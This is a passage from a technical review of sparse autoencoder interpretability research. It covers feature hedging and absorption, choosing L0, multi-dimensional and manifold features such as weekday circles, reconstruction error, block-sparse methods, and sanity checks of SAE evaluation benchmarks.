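| Features involved | Any correlated features | A parent and its child |
| Latents available | One feature lacks a latent | Both features have latents |
| Effect on the main latent | Encoder and decoder change in the same way | Encoder changes, decoder direction stays correct |
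| Worse when the dictionary is | Narrow | Wide |

When a parent feature has a child, hedging adds a positive part of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative part that stops the parent latent from firing. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. This worked almost perfectly on artificial data with three equally common children, but no single weight suited all the children when their frequencies differed. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores.

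To measure hedging in a language model, researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training the original SAE without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured how much the old directions changed within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the change measured in the same way for 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

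In Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and remained above zero even with 65,536. In one example, a single added latent came to represent links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it allows too few latents to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, for an average of two active features per input. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

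A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE started at the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. Four of its latents each acquired a positive part of the fifth, shared feature, but no part of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, they acquired a negative part instead, and when it was zero, they did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

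Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

Their proof that a low L0 causes mixing starts with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can fire only one of its two latents. Let P₁ be the share of inputs with only the first feature and P₁₂ the share with both, all at strength 1. Suppose the first latent tilts towards the second feature by an angle θ, while the second latent stays correct. The average squared error is then

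P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2θ)

Without a tilt, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, and the error is P₁₂. If P₁ = 0.3 and P₁₂ = 0.1, a tilt of about 17 degrees reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.07. The correct, untilted solution is therefore not a local minimum, and training moves away from it.

The proof doesn't explain the negative parts, because it predicts a positive tilt towards any feature that the SAE sometimes has to leave out, even an uncorrelated one. The difference probably comes from the biases, which the proof omits. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only need to account for deviations from that average. These deviations depend on the correlation, as in the single-latent case.

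A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE architectures by their reconstruction error at the same L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

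Correcting the L0 partway through training did not always help. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end of training.

### How to choose L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect way to detect mixing. If two otherwise perpendicular latents contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of the same extra feature, the cosine between their decoder directions is γ₁γ₂. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

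They applied the measure to SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks worked best at around the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 30 to 60 for most uses.

This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse for probing, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true L0, because a probe can perform well by combining several imperfect latents. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for identifying the best one. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6.

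A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

### Overlap without correlation

Overlapping directions cause errors even if the features are independent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that has no biases and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. If those are the true feature directions, each latent outputs the strength of its own feature plus any interference from overlapping features, or zero if the total is negative.

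In one example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and a third with strength 0.5 is perpendicular to both. The latents output 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

In another example, three features have directions at 120 degrees to one another and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's latents output 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable because equal amounts of the three features cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish these strengths from 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But a decoder that searched for the sparsest exact reconstruction would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which includes the second feature that the SAE misses.

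Cui and colleagues argue that these errors disappear when features are extremely sparse, because almost every input that activates any feature then activates only one. Their theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet this condition, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow. However, they note that TopK and JumpReLU encoders can tolerate some positive overlap.

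They also claim that the true directions minimise reconstruction error at any level of sparsity, provided the overlapping ones form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The claim is false for a ReLU SAE with a spare latent. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly, while three true directions 120 degrees apart leave an error whenever two features are active. The analysis omits the sparsity penalty, which would normally count against the four-latent solution. The examples therefore show what goes wrong when an encoder uses the true directions, but not what training will produce.

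In experiments with SAEs trained on 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer.

Their remedy, a reweighted SAE, multiplies the reconstruction error in each coordinate by a weight, with larger weights for coordinates that seem more monosemantic. They estimate monosemanticity from the variance. On Pythia-160M, automated interpretability scores rose at all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. It isn't clear that the theory explains the gain, because Sarawatula and Klindt found that whitening, which reduces the influence of high-variance directions instead of increasing it, improved single-latent probing on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

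In principle, a decoder can recover features that aren't extremely sparse. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k² to recover any combination of k active features. A method that searches for a sparse code can succeed with a number that grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder does no such search, which suggests trying a more powerful encoder.

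### A test with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this idea on artificial data that combines overlap, correlation and hierarchy. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is active, and siblings are never active together. Random correlations add further dependencies.

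The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and their L0 ranged from 15 to 45. The researchers matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and used F1 to score how well the latent detected that feature.

| Method | Reconstruction | Detection of features |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best SAE, with an F1 of about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate and nearly equal |
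| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| Supervised linear probes | Not applicable | F1 of 0.974 |

Matching pursuit, a more powerful encoder that chooses its latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but poor features. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap, it explained more of the variance but its F1 fell. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, so a more powerful encoder doesn't help if the learned dictionary is wrong.

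Stronger correlations also improved reconstruction for most architectures while slightly lowering F1, as hedging would predict. Correlation had a smaller effect than overlap, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlap and hierarchy, itself an extreme form of correlation, hid much of correlation's effect.

The linear probes unsurprisingly did better, since they had labels for each feature. They also covered the 4,096 most common features, which aren't necessarily the ones the SAEs learned. Still, their score shows that the activations contained enough information to detect these features accurately. Every feature in the data was a single direction, so nonlinear features can't explain the SAEs' errors. The results are less informative about how large these errors are in a language model, because nobody knows how strongly its features overlap or correlate.

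### Features that never occur apart

Better training can't separate features if the activations contain no evidence that they are separate. Suppose the second of two features always has r times the strength of the first. Every activation is then

a₁f₁ + ra₁f₂ = a₁(f₁ + rf₂)

When two features always fire together in a fixed ratio, their combined activations lie along one line, and any other pair of directions with the same weighted sum would produce identical activations. If the features are always active together but their strengths vary independently, the activations spread over a plane. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then recover the two directions from the shape of that spread, unless both strengths are Gaussian.

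The problem can also affect whole groups of features. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. Adding any vector w to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every activation unchanged:

(colour + w) + (shape − w) = colour + shape

The data can't determine the individual colour and shape directions, even though each colour occurs with more than one shape. A researcher could resolve this by adding inputs that have a colour but no shape, or by making an assumption, such as that colour directions are perpendicular to shape directions.

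In practice, two features can be almost impossible to separate even if they sometimes occur apart. Suppose one feature appears once in a million tokens, and the other is absent in only one in a thousand of those cases. A training set of a billion tokens would then contain about one example of the first feature on its own.

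## When a feature needs more than one dimension

Separating two directions makes sense only if they represent different features. The day of the week, for example, seems to occupy a plane in the residual stream, and splitting that plane into two directions does not produce two meaningful features.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, make this idea precise. They treat a feature as a set of coordinates and call it reducible if some rotation and shift divides the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

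- The groups are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that on some share of inputs b is zero and only a varies. The breed of a dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and no two breeds are active together.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Suppose a model places day j at the point (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7) and all seven days are equally common. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence. The variance is the same in every direction within the plane, so PCA can find the plane but its axes within it are arbitrary. ICA can't identify meaningful axes either, because there are no independent features to recover.

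Under the strict definition, seven exact points would count as a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. One index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. For weekdays in GPT-2, these were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. Typical groups of latents looked more reducible on both measures, with lower mutual information and a larger share of points in the band.

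### Finding circles with an SAE and PCA together

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in three steps:

1. Group the SAE's latents into clusters with similar decoder directions.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the latents in one cluster, leaving out activations on which none of them fires.
3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles.

The first step relies on the sparsity penalty. A few latents could span the weekday plane, but several would then have to fire for most days. The penalty favours using more latents that each cover a small part of the circle, and neighbouring latents should point in similar directions.

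Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the researchers found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in PC2 and PC3 because PC1 measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

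PCA on the whole residual stream would probably have missed these circles, since weekday names are rare and contribute little to the total variance. The SAE isolated the right subspace, but no single latent represented the circle. PCA then made the shape visible. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

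### Changing the day inside the model

The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, respectively. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about chance, even though it has both circles.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers took the activations at the day or month token, kept the top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. If the model uses this plane to identify the day, its answer should change to match the new day.

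In early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers suggested that it uses the angle to determine the day.

The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. The researchers measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means the model now prefers the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to the task's activations. At layer 6, the average was −2.32 with the same SAE plane and 0.03 with the fitted plane from layer 8. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE may have found a more robust feature.

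### One feature or seven related ones

A circle can also come from one-dimensional features that overlap with their neighbours, as in Prieto and colleagues' circle of months. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example with 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to vectors further away. Keeping only the top five eigenvectors of their similarity matrix turns them into a rippled circle.

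The interventions show that the weekday plane affects the answer, so the circle isn't an artefact of plotting. But we can't tell from them whether the plane contains one feature or seven. If the model has seven weekday features whose directions lie in the plane, about 51 degrees apart, then moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's is the same operation as turning off the Monday feature and turning on the Thursday one.

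In Mistral, activations for "very late on Monday" lie towards Tuesday on the circle, as they should if the feature represents continuous time. But a Monday feature and a weaker Tuesday feature would produce the same result, so intermediate times also don't settle whether the days are one circular feature or seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a multi-dimensional feature is purely statistical and doesn't depend on interventions. Still, the circle shows the order of the days, which a list of seven separate features leaves out.

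### How latents tile a curve

Gurnee and colleagues studied a feature with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs this number to predict where the next break falls in text wrapped at a fixed width. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that works across layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of these tracked the character count, each firing over a limited range, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

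The researchers also averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Researchers call the curve a feature manifold and say that the latents tile it, because each latent covers one stretch.

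The model represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, even though a linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not separate the counts well enough, while 150 perpendicular dimensions would use too much of the residual stream. Setting the subspace to zero had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within it changed where the model broke the line.

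The ten latents gave the researchers their first clue, but the curve was easier to work with. Gurnee and colleagues say that the many small pieces and interactions in a dictionary complicate the explanation. Automated labels may not help much, because they often miss what a latent does in counting, according to T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which extends the work to open models.

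A short calculation shows why an SAE would tile a circle. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions and reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using the two nearest latents. The average L1 penalty is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The penalty is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but adding more keeps reducing the penalty by less and less.

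Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this gradual improvement when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. They worried that a large SAE might spend most of its latents on a few common manifolds and never learn rarer features. Their model of the tradeoff has two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If α is below β, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is below α, it grows only as

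N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold. When its β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

Nobody knows the values of α and β for a real model, but two of Michaud and colleagues' results are reassuring. In their toy experiments, tiling stopped when the feature's distance from the origin varied as well as its angle, as it does in the cone-shaped weekday feature. The SAE then used about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, and more latents helped little. Extensive tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions. They found few of these in *Gemma Scope* SAEs, and the ones in the SAE they examined more closely were dead.

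The evidence from language models doesn't fit either possibility neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct manifolds such as weekdays, colours and temperature. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents matched the manifold's dimension, whereas it would have stopped improving at that point if the SAE had learned a compact basis. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, because the manifold is spread across many partly redundant latents. In the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

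Dilution also makes manifolds harder to find. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three manifolds and tested whether different similarity measures could group them correctly. Grouping by the similarity of decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed. This measure can miss related latents because two that span a plane can be perpendicular, and two that cover distant parts of a circle can point in opposite directions. Measures based on which latents fire together worked better. The test was small, but it suggests one reason why the earlier search found so few interpretable manifolds.

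### What the reconstruction leaves out

If a dictionary doesn't match the model's features, some of the mismatch should appear in its reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied this error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which also removed the massive activations at the first token.

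The best linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error vector e predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on new activations, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. Shrinkage, where the SAE makes reconstructions too short, can't explain most of this. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

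The researchers then added the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction. Whatever remained unexplained they called nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, its size hardly changed as the dictionary grew, provided L0 stayed the same. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, they fitted the total error with

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 m^−0.317

where m is the number of latents. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122, which gives these approximate values:

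| Latents | Total FVU | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 39% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 0.19 | 0.12 | 66% |

The last row assumes that both trends continue. Larger SAEs also tended to struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest that an SAE's reconstruction error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can represent, and mistakes the SAE itself introduces. Only the first shrinks as the dictionary grows. The first two should be mostly linear in the activation x, and the third mostly nonlinear, because the encoder is nonlinear. In a simulation, noise added to the activations showed up mainly in the linear part of the error, and noise added to the reconstructions mainly in the nonlinear part.

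They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small. Each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part still matters.

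A better search for the sparse code reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's failure to find the best code is not the main cause. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error. Manifolds might contribute to this error, because a latent that covers part of a curve switches on and off nonlinearly, but the researchers did not test this. For the linear part, they suggest giving the SAE a few dense directions exempt from the sparsity constraint, much as bypassing PC1 does for a single direction.

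### Learning blocks instead of directions

Block-sparse methods group a dictionary's directions and apply sparsity to the groups. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) write the reconstruction as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

where D_g contains the b directions in block g and z_g contains b coordinates, which can be positive or negative. In two of their three designs, only the k blocks with the longest z_g stay active. The third shrinks every block and removes the weakest. All three leave the coordinates within an active block free to vary, so one block can represent a whole circle. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) puts it, selection is sparse across concepts but dense within each one.

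Rotating the directions within a block, and its coordinates to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the individual directions have no special meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore run PCA on each block's output to see its shape. The search for circles also used a sparse autoencoder to find directions and PCA to show their shape, but here training has already grouped the directions.

On artificial data made from sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, individual blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of the matching shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Blocks also reduce the bits needed to record which directions are active. Identifying 120 active latents among 24,576 takes about 1,090 bits, while identifying 20 active blocks of six among 4,096 takes about 180. On the vision model DINOv3, the total description, which also counts coordinates and error, was shortest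 with two to four dimensions per block. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

All of their tests on trained networks used vision or image-generation models, so the typical block size in a language model could differ. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which also studies images, uses objects to guide how the groups are trained. Its groups responded to more consistent concepts than those of the three other methods it tested.

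For language models, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a more direct comparison. Its method, SASA, also has a penalty that encourages each block to use no more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi first show why ordinary SAEs struggle with features of several dimensions. If a feature fills d dimensions and only k latents can fire for it, with k below d, the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

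(1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

For a three-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the error takes about four times as many latents.

They then trained SASA and three types of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 24,576 directions and about 120 active at once. The table compares SASA with the best SAE on each measure:

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
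| First-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member from up to six coordinates | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Lower absorption scores are better. The family test scores a whole SASA block as one unit but each SAE latent separately, which may favour SASA. The test of identifying family members is fairer because it limits every method to six directions. SASA's weaker reconstruction is a real drawback, since recovering 98.7% of the loss leaves about four times as much unrecovered as recovering 99.7%. Its interpretability score may be lower because several related values are hard to describe in one label.

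When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block size from six dimensions to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%. A larger block, though, can combine features that a researcher would want to keep apart. In Mistral 7B, one block contained the months in a complete ring, but in GPT-2, a single six-dimensional block responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. A researcher could not tell from that block's overall activation which of the four was present.

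## Whether the usual scores can tell real features from artefacts

SASA's lower absorption and weaker reconstruction both come from indirect tests. Researchers can check such tests by applying them to SAEs that should score badly.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight tests into a standard suite and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven types:

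| Test | Procedure | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with the SAE's reconstructions | Whether the model still predicts text well |
| Automated interpretability | Use a written description of a latent to pick out the passages that activate it | Whether people can understand the latent |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on the best k latents | Whether a few latents match the concept |
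| Absorption | Look for first-letter latents that fail to fire | Whether general latents fire when they should |
| RAVEL | Swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country but not the language | Whether different attributes have different latents |
| Unlearning | Set latents for biology text to negative values | Whether an edit can remove one kind of knowledge and spare the rest |
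| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then zero the gender latents | Whether a few latents contain all of the unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one class and compare the damage to each class's classifier | Whether classes have separate latents |

The eight tests often rank types of SAE differently. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of them but reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstructions, but with an L0 above 200 they scored best on single-latent probing. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve the other scores, and they advise against combining the tests into one number. Several tests also need labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

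### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested reconstruction on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, then checked how many features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

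When every feature fired equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features fired thousands of times as often as the rarest. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. SAEs with the same reconstruction score can therefore learn very different dictionaries.

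These data are unusually crowded, so the recovery rates may not carry over to language models. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, so 20 active features produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then seem to be present at full strength by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 160 active random directions would produce interference with a standard deviation of only about 0.26.

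Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with correlations and hierarchies. TopK again came closest to the true features. But with 20 active latents, the SAEs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, so reconstruction was still useful for comparing them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used different training settings and a different measure, had found that Matryoshka SAEs were best at detecting features in these data, so it is unclear which architecture recovers features best.

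### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- A frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when the latent should fire.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random the direction that each latent responds to. The SAE still learns firing thresholds and decoder directions.
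- A soft-frozen decoder starts each direction at random and lets it move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
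| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on both.

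The gap in probing is also larger than it looks, because Karvonen and colleagues report that a single coordinate of the residual stream scores about 0.65 at this layer. The trained SAE improves on that by 0.07, the frozen decoder by 0.04 and the soft-frozen decoder by 0.01. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

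Editing scores are also hard to interpret because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, which averages how well an edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines scored similarly there, probably because the test wasn't working well for any SAE.

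### What a nearly random decoder can learn

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If its starting cosine with some feature is c, the highest cosine it can reach is

0.8c + 0.6√(1 − c²)

Training could give a latent a cosine of 0.6 with the feature even if its starting direction was perpendicular to it. With 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature should have a cosine of about 0.09, which training could raise to 0.67. That is just below the 0.7 that researchers often use to decide whether two latents match.

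Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent can contain a large part of a feature without pointing exactly at it. The encoder is also trained without constraints. Probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, so an SAE with useful encoder directions can score well even if its decoder directions are poor.

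Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the best achievable cosine to about 0.39. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The small drops in probing and editing are better evidence against those tests than the results at 0.8, because the decoder could learn much less at 0.95.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. If a partly random SAE can pass a test, passing it doesn't show whether a trained SAE has found the right directions. The baselines did differ clearly from trained SAEs on some measures. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, and the frozen decoder did much worse at editing.

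### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another check is to keep the SAE intact and randomise the transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

1. The ordinary trained model.
2. The model before any training.
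3. The trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
4. The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
5. A control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

They then sampled 100 latents per SAE and had a language model describe them. In the main test, called fuzzing, a language model received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

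In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random transformers overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Many reconstruction measures were also similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

These high scores may be correct, because the latents describe real properties of the activations, though not anything the transformer learned. Even in a random transformer, each token has a consistent embedding, and the residual stream carries it forward. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the token "Stark" or "tasks", and a description of that latent can be accurate. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their inputs and may even strengthen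 it.

The trained models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its top examples. If only one token activates the latent, H is zero. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Entropy alone isn't a sufficient test, since the noise control also had high entropy. But only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as a latent for an abstract concept should.

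### Training the same SAE again

If an SAE finds the model's own features, retraining it from a different random initialisation should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

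SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents in Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B. Both results are for MLPs rather than the residual stream. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched latents had less accurate descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If a researcher doesn't find a latent for some concept, another training run might still produce one.

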